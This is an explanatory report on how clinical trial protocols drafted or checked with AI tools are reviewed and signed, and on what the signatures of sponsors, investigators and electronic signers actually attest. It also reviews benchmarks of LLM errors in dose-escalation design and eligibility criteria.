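# Human sign-off on AI-assisted clinical trial protocols: who signs, what they must know, and who is liable

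## How a trial protocol is written and approved, and where AI comes in

A clinical trial protocol sets out a trial's purpose, who can take part, what treatment and procedures they receive, and how the results are analysed. Everyone involved works from it, including the doctor who decides whether a patient may join, the pharmacist who prepares the doses, and the statistician who works out whether the drug helped. A mistake in carrying out the protocol usually affects one patient or one hospital, but a design error, meaning a mistake in the protocol itself such as a wrong dose rule or too small a sample, can affect the whole trial.

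Large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on text, can draft, summarise and check documents. They have begun to do some of the writing and checking of trial protocols, but a named person still signs the protocol.

### From concept to internal approval

The sponsor is the company, institution or person that initiates a trial and takes primary responsibility for it. The duties of the sponsor and everyone else in a trial come largely from good clinical practice (GCP), the international standard for trials. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which drug regulators and industry agree on common rules, maintains that standard. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) published the current consolidated text in July 2026 as *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice*.

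In an invented but ordinary case, a company wants to test a new gout tablet in patients for the first time. The drug leaves the body through the kidneys. The company's physician starts by drafting a concept that states which patients to study, what to compare the drug with, and what result would count as a benefit. A clinical pharmacologist, who studies how the body absorbs and eliminates drugs, proposes doses based on earlier studies and adds a rule excluding people whose kidney function is below a certain level. The statistician calculates how many participants are needed to detect the hoped-for benefit and chooses the main analysis, whose details go into a separate statistical analysis plan. A medical writer assembles all this into one document and circulates drafts until reviewers have no further comments.

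Under GCP, the sponsor should assign each of these jobs to someone qualified for it. It should also check that there are enough safety and efficacy data to support the planned route, doses, duration and trial population. The sponsor may transfer any of the work to a contract research organisation (CRO), a firm that runs all or part of a trial for others, but it keeps ultimate responsibility.

Internal approval varies by company. Typically, the heads of the departments involved read a near-final draft, and then the signatory, who signs for the sponsor, approves it. None of them redoes all the work. The physician trusts the statistician on the sample size, and the statistician trusts the pharmacologist on the kidney threshold. But unlike every later reader, they can look up the study reports on the company's own servers and call the person who chose a number.

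### The regulator, the ethics committee and the site

Before the trial starts, the sponsor applies to the drug regulator. In the United States, it files an investigational new drug application (IND) with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In the EU, the authorities of the countries where the trial will run decide on the application. The regulator's scientists read the protocol alongside the laboratory, manufacturing and earlier clinical data that the sponsor has filed. They can ask whether those data support the dose and the kidney rule, but they trust that the sponsor has reported the data completely and honestly.

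An ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, reviews the trial to protect its participants. EMA's text of the GCP guideline recommends at least five members, including one whose main interest is outside medical science and one who is independent of the institution. Together, the members should be able to judge the trial's science, medicine and ethics, and they may consult outside experts. The committee reviews the protocol, the consent form, the recruitment advertisements, any payments to participants and the investigator's qualifications. It also reviews the Investigator's Brochure, the sponsor's summary of what is known about the drug. For the gout tablet, the committee therefore learns about the pharmacology mostly from what the sponsor wrote. It can request any other document it needs, but the standard list does not include the calculation behind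 a kidney threshold.

The investigator, the clinician responsible for running the trial at a site, considers whether the protocol is practical, including whether the clinic sees enough such patients and whether the nurses can manage the visits. The sponsor should provide the protocol and the brochure with "sufficient time" to review them, and the investigator then signs the protocol, or an equivalent contract, to confirm agreement. After signing, the investigator should follow the protocol and depart from it only to remove an immediate hazard to a participant. If the kidney threshold is wrong in a way that nobody at the site can see, an investigator who follows the protocol will apply the wrong threshold.

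The first participant can join once the ethics committee has documented its approval and the participant has consented. Later changes to the approved protocol are made through formal amendments. The committee must also approve these in advance, except for urgent safety measures and, where local rules allow, purely logistical or administrative changes. It can use a faster procedure for minor changes.

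The regulator, the committee and the investigator check the design almost independently on questions of fairness, consent or feasibility. Their checks on a number deep in the dosing section are much less independent than they look, because all three start from what the sponsor sent them.

### The protocol as a set of fields

Most protocols are still PDF or Word files that staff translate by hand into operational plans, according to pharmaphorum's *From static documents to strategic capability*. Every sponsor has had its own layout. ICH developed M11 as a common format and adopted its guideline, *Clinical Electronic Structured Harmonised Protocol (CeSHarP)* (2025), on 19 November 2025. FDA released the American edition of the template, *M11 Clinical Electronic Structured Harmonized Protocol (CeSHarP)* (2026), in May 2026. FDA labels its version of the guideline nonbinding, so an American sponsor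 may still use another format.

The template works much like a form. The top two levels of headings are fixed, and a sponsor with nothing to put under one keeps the heading and writes "Not applicable". Some sentences appear word for word in every protocol. Square brackets mark fields with a list of permitted values, such as the trial phase, and angle brackets mark places for free text, such as the title. The title page has a place for the sponsor's signatory. For an amendment, the sponsor gives the approximate share of participants already enrolled, picks a primary reason from a list, and answers yes or no to whether the change is likely to have a substantial impact on participants' safety or rights.

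The template comes with a technical specification that defines each field and sets rules such as whether it is compulsory and how many values it can hold. Software can therefore find the exclusion criteria in the same place in every protocol, whichever company wrote it, and can also write them there. Manent's EMA presentation, *ICH M11 Tools for clinical protocols*, lists "Enabling advanced AI use cases" among the new format's benefits for regulators. Medical writers are also changing how they think of the protocol. A webinar abstract in CORE Reference's *News Summary May 2026* (2026) presents the M11 protocol as a reusable source document.

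Much of the saving comes from reusing the protocol's content in other documents. For example, the software company Medable offers an AI agent that converts a protocol into a standard machine-readable file, so that an amendment carries through to connected documents without anyone retyping it, according to R&D World. An error in the protocol, such as a wrong threshold for kidney function, would carry through to those documents too.

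M11 does not prevent that. Its documents specify where content goes in a protocol, and ICH states in the guideline that they neither explain how to design a good trial nor describe a well-crafted protocol. A protocol can therefore have every field complete and correctly formatted and still have a design that will hurt people or waste their time.

### What the software does

Drafting is the most visible use of AI in writing protocols. The consultancy Deloitte built a drafting tool for AstraZeneca on Anthropic's LLM, Claude. Deloitte's *Accelerate clinical trial start-up* explains the steps. The software searches earlier protocols and the scientific literature for relevant passages, drafts the narrative sections with in-text citations, and merges them with AstraZeneca's standard wording. Writers then question the sources, revise the draft and send it round the departments.

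Some researchers use off-the-shelf LLMs to draft protocols. *From RAGs to riches* (Markey, El-Mansouri and colleagues, 2024) evaluated the protocol sections one such model generated for a broad range of diseases and trial phases. Other researchers have built tools for single parts of the protocol. *POET* (2026) presents a framework in which an LLM generates eligibility criteria, the rules on who may join a trial, using prompts that steer it along chosen dimensions of meaning. Eligibility criteria are an obvious target because they are laborious to write and thousands of old ones are available to learn from.

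Other tools are used to design the trial before anyone drafts the protocol. Fierce Biotech's *Bristol Myers and Evinova pen global development partnership* reports that Bristol Myers Squibb is deploying software from Evinova, a firm AstraZeneca launched, to look for cheaper and more efficient trial designs. Some AI companies simulate whole trials on virtual patients in a month or less. A McKinsey partner says in KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* that drugmakers are only "dipping their toes" into these simulations.

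In a more consequential example, Sanofi told reporters that an AI-enabled approach let it skip a dose-selection study for its asthma drug lunsekimig and save at least a year, according to Ya Libnan's *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026). A human may write every word of the next protocol in such a case, but the dose would still be based partly on a model's output. A reviewer who asked only whether AI wrote the text would not find this out.

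Checking tools work on an existing protocol. In the tool sold by the data company Phesi, an LLM extracts the visits, procedures, endpoints and eligibility criteria from the document. A second LLM rereads the protocol and audits the extraction, giving each finding a quotation from the source, a suggested fix and a confidence level. The user accepts or dismisses each finding. Conventional rule-based software then scores the protocol's complexity against past trials, as Pharmaceutical Manufacturer's *Phesi launches protocol complexity analysis module* explains. The term "AI" is ambiguous for tools like this, which combine LLMs with fixed rules. In *Emerging Programs AI Workgroup Meeting #5* (2025), from the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI), workgroup members complained that people apply the label to both fixed rules and generative models, which confuses discussion of risk.

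### Why writing and checking differ for the reviewer

If a drafting tool wrote the gout protocol's eligibility section from older protocols, the kidney threshold may come from a trial of a different drug, one that leaves the body through the liver. The sentence will still read well. Possibly no person decided on the number, so the reviewer has nobody to ask and must find the reason for it or discover that there is none. The same is true of every other sentence that involves a decision. Omissions are worse because nothing on the page shows that something is missing.

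If the pharmacologist wrote the section and a tool checked it, the reviewer can ask the pharmacologist for the reasons behind it. The reviewer's job is to rule on each finding and keep in mind what the tool compared. If the same threshold appears under eligibility and dosing, a consistency check will raise no finding, even if the threshold is wrong in both places. The danger is that people may take an empty list of findings to mean that the section is correct.

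Actual workflows mix the two. In the process Deloitte describes, an AI helps write the drafts, and AI agents then run quality checks on them before the wider review begins. Whoever signs the protocol needs to know which passages a person worked out and which a person only read.

### Who uses it, and on whose word

AstraZeneca has spoken most openly about using AI to draft protocols. In March 2025, Vaishali Goyal, its generative AI lead for research and development IT, described a protocol tool that the company had built with its medical writers (Borfitz, 2025, *AstraZeneca Scaling Up Use of Generative AI to Help Reach 2030 Ambitions*). The tool first covered only some sections and focused on later-stage cancer trials. Four out of five writers found it useful for the protocol's summary. This is a modest claim, and the summary is one of the easier sections to draft from existing text.

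Deloitte later made bolder claims. It said AstraZeneca had used the tool for two protocols, with six more planned, and that clinical scientists and medical writers had saved about 50% of their time. The 50% figure comes from Deloitte, the vendor, which gives no baseline or method for it, and two protocols are a small sample.

Bristol Myers Squibb executives have described the company's use of AI but given no figures. The company has adopted the software firm Faro's platform as its system of record for protocol design. In Faro's press release (2026), Bryan Campbell, a senior vice president, says this will let the company scale AI-enabled workflows responsibly. The platform offers tools for drafting sections, checking consistency and simulating the visit schedule to estimate the burden on patients. Another senior vice president, Michael Pourdehnad, says in TechRadar's *Anthropic wants to use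 Claude AI to help discover new lifesaving drugs* that Claude produced a robust first analysis of development options from a single prompt, work that would otherwise have taken several days.

Wider industry surveys are less specific. Seven large drugmakers and six smaller biotech companies said in January 2026 that AI was helping them draft regulatory documents and find trial sites and participants, according to Aaj TV's *Drugmakers turn to AI to speed trials, regulatory submissions* (2026). It is unclear how many of those documents were protocols. Phesi's figure of 10 to 25% for typical reductions in cost and complexity is self-reported.

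The most useful outside evaluation comes from two buyers: CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccines against epidemics, and PATH, a global health non-profit. They wanted to know whether market-ready tools could speed up protocol writing during an outbreak. A committee scored the ten proposals they received, and each short-listed vendor then had to produce a draft protocol, a consent form and one other document from the same outbreak scenario. *Accelerating outbreak clinical trials* (Wairimu, 2026) reports that several tools sped up early drafting, but that some gaps still took substantial expert work to close and the tools varied widely in maturity and supporting evidence. CEPI and PATH published no scores and, as of July 2026, were still planning a controlled pilot.

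It is fairly safe to say that some of the largest sponsors use AI on protocols, but how often they use it and to what effect is much less certain. Vendors and sponsors say that people remain in control, and participants in the CTTI workgroup called human review non-negotiable, but these assurances don't include how many errors the reviewers caught. The regulator, the ethics committee and the investigator all rely on someone at the sponsor having known why the kidney threshold was set where it is, and the signature is the visible evidence that someone did. When a machine wrote or checked the text, it is unclear what a human signature adds.

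## What AI tools get right and wrong in trial design

Language models could write in the style of a protocol well before they could make the decisions in one. When Markey and colleagues had GPT-4 write sections on eligibility and endpoints (the results a trial measures) for 14 diseases, the drafts scored over 99% for medical terminology but just over 40% for clinical thinking and logic, which measured how closely they followed regulators' recommendations. For a tuberculosis trial, GPT-4 proposed excluding people with HIV, diabetes, liver disease or kidney disease. But regulators want these trials to include people with HIV, because so many tuberculosis patients also have it, and people with the other conditions where feasible.

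GPT-4 did much better when the researchers let it look things up in regulatory guidance, a trial registry and the scientific literature, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Its score for clinical logic roughly doubled, to about 80%, and its score for eligibility criteria rose from about 33% to 86%. These figures deserve some caution because GPT-4 did part of the scoring and the researchers work for Boston Consulting Group, which was already deploying such systems. They also scored each section separately, so a draft lost no points if its eligibility rules clashed with its endpoints.

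GPT-4 is several generations old, and retrieval fixes mistakes like the tuberculosis one because a document contains the right answer. For other design decisions, no document contains the answer, so someone has to work it out from facts scattered across the protocol and facts that nobody wrote down.

### Choosing how to raise the dose

In the first trial of a new cancer drug, nobody knows what dose people can tolerate. Doctors start low and raise the dose in steps, watching for dose-limiting toxicities, which are side effects severe enough to count against going higher. The statistical design is the rule for choosing the next dose from those observations. In the oldest common design, 3+3, three patients receive a dose, and the next group gets a higher one if none has a dose-limiting toxicity. A newer method, BOIN, compares the share of patients with toxicity so far against limits calculated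 in advance. Other designs handle toxicity that appears late, vary the doses of two drugs, or weigh a drug's benefit against its harm.

Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TrialDesignBench*, tested how well five LLMs choose among these designs. Starting from about 70,800 trial records, they kept 617 early-phase cancer trials with a public protocol and a linked publication. They didn't treat the design that each trial had actually used as the right answer, because FDA's Project Optimus has changed what a good design is. Sponsors used to look for the highest dose patients could tolerate, and FDA now wants them to look for the dose with the best balance of safety and efficacy. (A drafting tool that copies from old protocols has the same problem, since it copies designs that experts might no longer choose.)

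The researchers instead wrote a decision tree with detailed rules that captured how experienced statisticians make the choice, applied it to every trial, and had experts review the answers. The answers fell into eleven classes, and a model got credit for naming any method in the right class, so 3+3 and BOIN counted as the same answer. For 142 of the 617 trials, the right answer was to recommend no design, because the trial wasn't really searching for a dose. The models never saw the original design or the trial's results.

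Each model went through the trials five times with different information. These are the average scores across the five models:

| What the model received | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Background, rationale and objectives | 0.436 | 0.225 |
| The same, plus 14 basic facts such as the toxicity definition and observation period | 0.614 | 0.307 |
| Background and basic facts, plus factors that experts had inferred | 0.806 | 0.531 |
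| Background and basic facts, plus the decision tree | 0.715 | 0.547 |
| All of the above | 0.868 | 0.728 |

The second row is closest to what a drafting tool would have in ordinary use, and its two scores are far apart. Accuracy is the share of all trials that the model got right. Balanced accuracy is that share calculated within each class of design and then averaged over the classes, so a class with 20 trials counts as much as a class with 400. The difference matters here because 425 of the 617 trials belong to one class, the standard designs for a single drug. A program that always recommended a standard design would have an accuracy of 0.69, higher than the models' average of 0.614. Its balanced accuracy would be very low, because it would get every trial in the other classes wrong.

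When given the least information, Llama 4 Maverick had the best accuracy of the five models, 0.749, but its balanced accuracy was only 0.219, probably because it defaulted to the standard answer.

Balanced accuracy is the more useful number for someone about to sign a protocol. A tool can get most ordinary trials right by defaulting to the usual design, but a wrong design is more likely to get through when the trial is unusual. The exact value is unreliable, though, because two of the classes contain a single trial each and another contains four, so one answer can change the average a lot.

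The gains in the lower rows are more solid, because all five models improved both times. Giving the models the factors that experts had inferred raised balanced accuracy by 0.224. These factors included whether side effects would appear late relative to the pace of enrolment, and whether a trial of two drugs had to find a dose for both. Giving them the decision tree instead raised it by 0.240. Each model answered the tree's yes-or-no questions with a reason for each answer, and ordinary code followed the answers to a design. The tree contains no facts about the particular trial, so the models' errors without it apparently came in part from not addressing the right questions.

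With both kinds of help, Claude Opus 5 reached an accuracy of 0.955 and a balanced accuracy of 0.764. The other four models date from 2025, so a current model may well do better than the averages in the table. But with both kinds of help, the models were using difficult inferences that experts had already made and following the same tree that had produced the answer key. A sponsor can't count on having either kind of help when a tool drafts a protocol for a new drug.

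### Where the models went wrong

The runs with the decision tree showed which question each model got wrong. The models gave more wrong answers about whether toxicity appears too late for a standard design than about all the other questions combined. Their answers to that question differed from the answer key in 26% of trials, and in 12% even when they were given the experts' inferred factors, including the relevant ratio already calculated.

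The models also had trouble with drug combinations. If a trial adds a new drug to a standard treatment whose dose is already settled, only the new drug's dose needs to be found, but the models sometimes recommended a design for finding both doses. They recognised only 20% to 45% of the trials that did need a combination design.

A disagreement with the answer key isn't always a mistake, though. The key comes from one group's way of choosing designs, and Tang and colleagues say it isn't a unique gold standard. Several designs are often defensible for the same trial. One of the researchers, Ying Yuan, helped develop BOIN, the recommended method for 366 of the 617 trials, although scoring by class reduces any effect of that preference. For simplicity, the rules also assume that no trial has useful prior information to build into its design, but some real trials do.

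The experts also found the combination question difficult. They first labelled 51 trials as needing a combination design, then moved 31 of them to single-drug designs after a second look. No human statisticians took the test, so we can't tell whether 0.307 is worse than a sponsor's own statistician would score with the same 14 facts. The benchmark is fairly convincing evidence of where the models are weak, but it doesn't measure how often a sponsor that used them would end up with a dangerous trial.

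### Six patients before the first result

Late toxicity matters because a trial can give several patients too high a dose before doctors find out. Suppose a new cancer drug can inflame the liver, and the inflammation takes about two months to appear. The trial enrols one patient every ten days, so the first starts on day 0 and others start on days 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. By day 60, when the doctors learn whether the first patient's liver is all right, six people have already taken the drug at a dose that may be too high.

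Under the benchmark's rules, the choice of design depends first on whether the protocol makes everyone wait for the full observation period before the dose goes up. If it does, a standard design is fine, however quickly patients arrive. If the dose can go up sooner, the trial needs a time-to-event design, which also counts patients who are still under observation. Someone who has gone 30 of the 60 days without trouble provides some evidence that the dose is safe, but less than someone who has finished. If the protocol doesn't specify whether to wait, the rules call for a time-to-event design when the observation period divided by the time between patients is 4 or more. For this trial, that ratio is 60 divided by 10, or 6.

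Waiting for each group to finish observation before starting the next dose is safe but slow. A group of three takes 20 days to enrol, and the last of them needs another 60 days of observation, so each dose takes 80 days. Five doses would take over a year, and during that time patients with advanced cancer would arrive when the trial had no place for them. The sponsor therefore has good reason to want a faster design.

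Suppose a drafting tool takes the toxicity section from older chemotherapy protocols, where the side effects of interest appear within weeks. Under the draft, the site treats three patients, observes each for 28 days, and raises the dose if none has a dose-limiting toxicity. The patients start on days 0, 10 and 20, and the last observation period ends on day 48. No dose-limiting toxicity has appeared, so three more patients start on the higher dose on days 50, 60 and 70. But the liver results for the first group aren't complete until day 80. By then six people have taken the drug, and three of them received the higher dose before anyone had shown the lower one to be safe.

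To see the problem in this protocol, a reviewer has to compare the 28-day observation period with two numbers from other documents. The two-month delay is in an article about a related drug, and the enrolment rate is in a feasibility spreadsheet. Nothing in the protocol itself looks wrong, because 28 days is a familiar observation period, every section gives the same number, and the rule for raising the dose comes from a textbook. If a patient is harmed, a dispute over liability may well depend on whose job it was to make the comparison.

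The observation period also needs careful reading. The benchmark's rules include a warning that toxicity checks every three weeks for nine weeks mean an observation period of 63 days, not 21. If a patient enrolls every ten days, using 21 days instead would lower the ratio from about 6 to about 2, and the fallback rule would then lead to a standard design.

The enrolment rate is also uncertain. For the benchmark, the researchers could estimate it from the dates of completed trials. If a trial of 30 patients lasted 350 days, for example, they would subtract the last patient's 60-day observation period and divide the remaining 290 days by the 29 gaps between patients to get an average of ten days between enrolments. The signatory has only a forecast, and if the site enrols faster than expected, more patients will take the drug before the first result, even though the protocol has not changed.

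### Plausible criteria with the wrong threshold

A drafting tool can get eligibility criteria slightly wrong in many places. *POET* tested GPT-4.1 on 1,235 inclusion criteria from 344 real trials, hiding one criterion at a time and having the model propose the missing one. An LLM then scored the first proposal against the hidden criterion, from 0 (unrelated) to 3 (equivalent).

GPT-4.1 scored an average of 1.39 when it was told what kind of criterion was missing, such as a laboratory value, and 0.54 without that hint. For rare criteria, the averages were only 0.50 with the hint and 0.15 without it. Clinicians need the most help with rare criteria because they already remember the common ones.

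The scores are low partly because a proposal could be sensible and still differ from the hidden criterion, so a score of 1 doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-4.1 made a mistake. Two clinicians also scored the guided and unguided proposals for a sample of 100 hidden criteria. They gave the same score to 145 of the 200 proposals, and the LLM judge matched them on 77% of those. The 77% figure excludes the proposals on which the clinicians disagreed, which were probably the hardest to judge, so the LLM judge may look more reliable than it is.

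The examples are more worrying than the averages. One HIV trial required a CD4 count, a measure of the immune cells that HIV destroys, of less than 250. GPT-4.1 proposed a count greater than 100, which would admit someone with a count of 400, whom the real rule excludes, and exclude someone with a count of 50, whom the real rule admits. Another trial required a viral load between 500 and 20,000, and GPT-4.1 proposed anything above 1,000, with no upper limit. The researchers present both as good matches, and they do match by topic. Each proposal names the right test, uses the right units and reads like a normal criterion, but a trial that used it would enrol a different group of people.

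### AI as a checker

Another tool might be able to find mistakes like these in the drafting tools' work. Shin, Bhat and Ramanathan (2025), in *Large Language Models for Clinical Trial Protocol Assessments*, gave 15 published protocols and their statistical analysis plans to GPT-4o and told it to act as an FDA reviewer with 20 years of experience. The median length of the documents for one trial was 178 pages, and the longest set was 620 pages.

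GPT-4o was good at finding basic facts. One of the researchers checked its answers about nine features of each trial, such as the disease, the sample size and the primary endpoint, against the protocols and found that 95% were correct. It got the disease, the treatment and the comparison group right in all 15 trials. In one trial it failed to find the planned sample size of 34,000, but its answer flagged the gap and included an offer to search further, so a user would know to look for the figure.

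Other mistakes came with no such warning. For one cancer trial, GPT-4o used an outdated version of the analysis plan, so it reported the old endpoints and listed an independent committee as the judge of whether tumours had shrunk. A note at the end of the document recorded that the sponsor had since made overall survival the only primary endpoint and left the tumour assessments to the investigators. Shin and colleagues point out that a human reviewer might have missed the note too.

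GPT-4o sometimes supplied useful details that the text left out. In a study of the antiviral drug maribavir, the analysis plan only implied the equation for testing whether the amount of drug in the blood rises in proportion to the dose. GPT-4o worked out the standard test and how to interpret it. So a checking tool can fill some gaps in a document, at least when the missing details are standard practice.

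Still, the 95% score measures reading and gives little evidence of how well the tool finds errors. The researchers planted no mistakes in the protocols and had no access to protocols that FDA had sent back for revision, which they acknowledge would have made a stronger test. They cite an analysis of 52 protocols submitted to the Gates Foundation, a major funder of trials. The foundation's expert reviewers made a median of 28 recommendations per protocol and rated 47% of them high priority, most often on statistics, trial procedures and the treatment or its dose. A good test of a checking tool would give it those 52 protocols and count how many of the high-priority problems it found.

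A second LLM can check the first, as in Phesi's tool, but the two may disagree about what counts as good work. The researchers had both ChatGPT and another LLM, Grok, grade GPT-4o's reviews of the analysis plans. ChatGPT gave its own reviews 95% for clinical interpretability, while Grok gave them 53%. Their scores were much closer on whether the reviews had identified the primary outcome correctly, which makes sense because the plan states the primary outcome and both graders could look it up.

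### Testing a design on past patients

Another approach is to test the design on real patients' records. EmulatRx, a Weill Cornell Medicine system evaluated in *Nature Communications* in July 2026, divides the work among five LLM agents. One extracts eligibility criteria, treatments and outcomes from past studies. Another turns these into searches of electronic health records, a third checks that the design makes medical sense, and a fourth estimates how the treatment would perform. The fifth coordinates the others. Weill Cornell Medicine's *AI Research Team Could Streamline Clinical Trial Design* explains that the system imitates a trial by applying its criteria, treatment groups and follow-up to patients who have already received ordinary care.

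This can reveal problems that reading the protocol would miss. A reasonable-looking criterion may exclude most of a hospital's patients, or a treatment may help one group and put another at risk. The researchers tested the system on records covering heart failure, septic shock, kidney injury, Alzheimer's disease and Parkinson's disease, and it reproduced many of the treatment effects reported in earlier trials. The university's account doesn't give the number it failed to reproduce. The underlying LLMs may also have been trained on the results of those trials, which would make reproducing them easier than predicting the results of a new trial.

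An expert can follow the agents' exchanges, pause the process and correct a decision, and the system uses the corrections in later work. Weill Cornell Medicine says the system needs broader validation before clinical or commercial use. It would also be little help with the liver example, because hospital records contain no data on the effects of a drug that nobody has taken yet.

### Which errors a reader can see

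The errors in these studies differ in what a reviewer would need in order to notice them.

Some errors are visible on the page. If the summary gives one dose and the treatment section another, a careful reader can spot the conflict without any other source, and software that extracts facts as well as GPT-4o did should find most such conflicts. A reader who knows the subject can also easily spot some of the checkers' own mistakes. In one cancer trial, GPT-4o listed PD-L1, a tumour marker, as a measure of pharmacodynamics (what a drug does to the body), probably because pharmacodynamics is usually shortened to PD.

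Reviewers can catch other errors only by checking a source. The tuberculosis exclusions look prudent to a reviewer who hasn't read the guidance, and the CD4 rule looks fine to one who hasn't considered which patients the trial is meant to study. In an HIV vaccine trial, GPT-4o reported a two-sided statistical test where the plan specified a one-sided test. Both are normal choices, so a reviewer would have to check the plan to find the error. Citations help a reviewer find the right source, but they need checking too. In the test by Markey and colleagues, the references in the retrieval-based drafts were correct and appropriate nearly 80% of the time.

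Omissions are the hardest errors to notice. When Shin and colleagues asked GPT-4o which guidelines applied to each trial, it cited guidance on multiple comparisons for two of them but not for a trial with nine treatment groups, where false positives from so many comparisons are an obvious concern. The list for that trial looked complete, with documents from regulators around the world. The liver example also omits a comparison. It states the 28-day period but never compares it with the two-month delay or the enrolment rate, and no single source would prompt the reviewer to do so.

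The decision tree in *TrialDesignBench* suggests a partial remedy, which is to require every draft to include a written answer to "Could toxicity appear after the dose has gone up?" and the numbers behind it. This gives a statistician something to check where the tool might otherwise have overlooked the issue. The check is necessary because the models got that question wrong in about a quarter of the trials, even when prompted with it directly as part of the tree. That error rate doesn't show how often human reviewers would catch a wrong answer.

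## Who signs the protocol and what the signature means

To catch the error in the liver example, someone had to compare the 28-day observation period with a journal article and an enrolment spreadsheet. Several people sign the protocol or its accompanying forms, and all of them could sign honestly even if nobody had made that comparison. The wording around their signatures mostly concerns who has authority to approve the trial and what people promise to do once it starts.

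### The sponsor's signature on the title page

The title page of the M11 template has one line for the date the sponsor approved the protocol and another for the signatory. FDA's edition suggests giving the signatory's name, title, signature and date. Both entries are conditional, and the sponsor can instead state where it keeps the information, for example in an electronic signature system.

That option is convenient for a company that approves documents electronically, and it keeps signatures out of a document that often becomes public. But an ethics committee member who opens the protocol may find only a reference to a system that outsiders can't log into. Under GCP, documents that the sponsor has signed to confirm review or approval are essential records. Regulators, auditors and, where appropriate, ethics committees can request them.

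The template's signature line has no statement for the signatory to affirm. The GCP guideline is similarly brief. In EMA's text, the protocol should give the name and title of whoever is "authorised to sign" it and its amendments for the sponsor. A company can authorise someone without technical expertise, such as a vice president who has never calculated a sample size. The guideline's glossary defines a signature as a mark that shows "expression of will" and lets others verify who made it. A signature on the title page therefore shows only that a particular person meant to sign, unless the company adds wording that gives it further meaning.

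The EU Clinical Trials Regulation of 2014 governs trials of medicines in the EU, and its Annex I lists what an application must contain. The protocol must give the names and functions of the sponsor's representatives who are authorized to sign it or any substantial modification to it, but the annex doesn't prescribe what they affirm by signing.

The sponsor also designates a "Medical Expert Contact", whom the template lists below the signatory. This fits a duty in the GCP guideline to have medical staff readily available to advise on questions about the trial. An investigator who doubts the kidney threshold in the gout protocol would probably find this the most useful name on the page. But the expert doesn't sign anything in that role, and may or may not have helped set the threshold.

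Signatories need to take particular care with amendments. The template provides a table for the changes, with a brief reason for each, but the sponsor can leave out minor edits such as clarifications and corrected typing errors, and can put the marked-up text in a separate document. If someone uses an LLM to tidy up a section during an amendment and it changes "below 60" to "60 or below", the change could pass as a clarification and be left out of the table, where a signatory who reads only the table would miss it.

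### The application to FDA

In the United States, someone also signs for the sponsor on Form FDA 1571, the cover form for an IND. The protocol is one item on the form's checklist of contents. In the May 2026 edition, FDA's *Investigational New Drug Application (IND)* (2026), the signer makes four commitments:

- The sponsor will not start the trial until 30 days after FDA receives the application, unless FDA permits an earlier start.
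- It will not begin or continue a study that FDA has placed on hold.
- An IRB that meets FDA's requirements will review and approve each study.
- The sponsor will follow all other applicable regulatory requirements.

The signer does not vouch for the protocol in any of these commitments. The last one is broad, and a lawyer might try to bring a badly designed trial under it, but a signer could read all four carefully and still see no reason to check the dosing section. The same form covers later submissions, including new protocols, amendments, annual reports and meeting requests, so its wording can't be very specific about any of them. The form includes a warning that a wilfully false statement is a crime, but most of what the signer affirms is a promise about future conduct.

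Under FDA's instructions for the form (FDA, 2023), a company names an authorised representative, who must sign in person. An individual who both initiates and conducts a trial signs as its sponsor-investigator. The instructions also require a countersignature if the signer neither lives nor has a place of business in the United States. The countersigner must be an attorney, agent or other authorised official who does. This gives FDA a US address to write to, but the countersigner would not be expected to have checked details such as the dose.

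Two other lines on the form name the person responsible for monitoring the trial's conduct and progress and the person responsible for evaluating information about the drug's safety. Neither person has to sign. These lines come closer to what a reader of an AI-assisted protocol would want because they link a named person to a defined job, but the form has no equivalent line for the person who chose the dose or calculated the sample size.

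### The investigator's signatures

Under the GCP guideline, either the investigator or the institution can sign to confirm a site's agreement to the protocol, so at some hospitals the signature could come from a contracts office. The sponsor should obtain agreement to follow the approved protocol and GCP, record and report data properly, keep records, and allow monitoring and inspections. These commitments all concern how the site will run the trial, so an investigator who thinks the design is mediocre but safe can sign in good conscience.

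The same guideline is much more explicit about the investigator's signature on a participant's consent form. In EMA's text, that signature attests that the participant consented freely, and that someone accurately explained the information and the participant apparently understood it. The guideline has no similar sentence for the protocol, such as one attesting that the investigator has considered whether the dose rules are safe for patients at the site. Institutions that adopt the guideline don't necessarily add one. UW–Madison IRB's *Additional Requirements for Clinical Trials (ICH-GCP)*, for instance, repeats the line about confirming agreement almost word for word.

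For a trial under an IND, the investigator also signs Form FDA 1572, the Statement of Investigator. FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains how to complete it for these trials, and the University of Utah's *UUSOP-16* (2025) tells staff not to use it for any others. On the form, the investigator agrees to follow the current protocol and to notify the sponsor before changing it, except when a change is needed to protect participants. Other commitments are to conduct or supervise the trial personally, meet the rules on consent and ethics review, and report adverse experiences to the sponsor. FDA's *Guidance for Industry* also lists the duties to keep accurate records, make them available for inspection, and ensure that staff know their obligations.

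The only statement about reading on FDA's form covers the Investigator's Brochure, not the protocol. The investigator affirms having read and understood the brochure, including the drug's potential risks and side effects. This could matter in the liver example because, under the GCP guideline, the brochure should discuss published reports on related drugs where appropriate, to help investigators anticipate adverse reactions. If the sponsor did this well, the investigator has read about the two-month delay and has also agreed to follow a protocol that observes patients for 28 days. However, signing the form doesn't commit the investigator to comparing the two.

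Because the investigator agrees to follow the "current" protocol, the promise covers later versions too. An investigator who signed when the protocol was written entirely by people may later be bound to follow an amendment that software drafted. Utah's procedure calls for an updated form when an investigator takes on a new protocol under the same IND, but not just because the form's printed expiry date has passed.

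### What an electronic signature records

eCFR's *Part 11—Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), in the US government's online code of regulations, contains FDA's conditions for treating an electronic signature as equal to a handwritten one. A signed electronic record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and what the signature means, "such as review, approval, responsibility, or authorship". This information must also appear whenever someone displays or prints the record. The company has to verify the signer's identity, and nobody else may use or inherit the signature. The signature must also be linked to its record, so that nobody can easily copy it onto another one.

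The requirement to state a meaning is useful because the company has to choose a word, but it's easy to satisfy. The four meanings are only examples, and a system that stamps "approval" on everything would comply. The requirement covers electronic records, so an ink signature on a paper protocol needs no stated meaning under Part 11. The regulation also doesn't specify which documents need a signature.

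Part 11 also doesn't require the signer to have opened the document, so an executive could approve ten protocols in a couple of minutes and meet every technical condition. Signing with an ordinary login takes at least two identifying components, such as a user code and a password. When someone signs several documents in one continuous session, only the first signature requires all the components, and later ones can use just the password.

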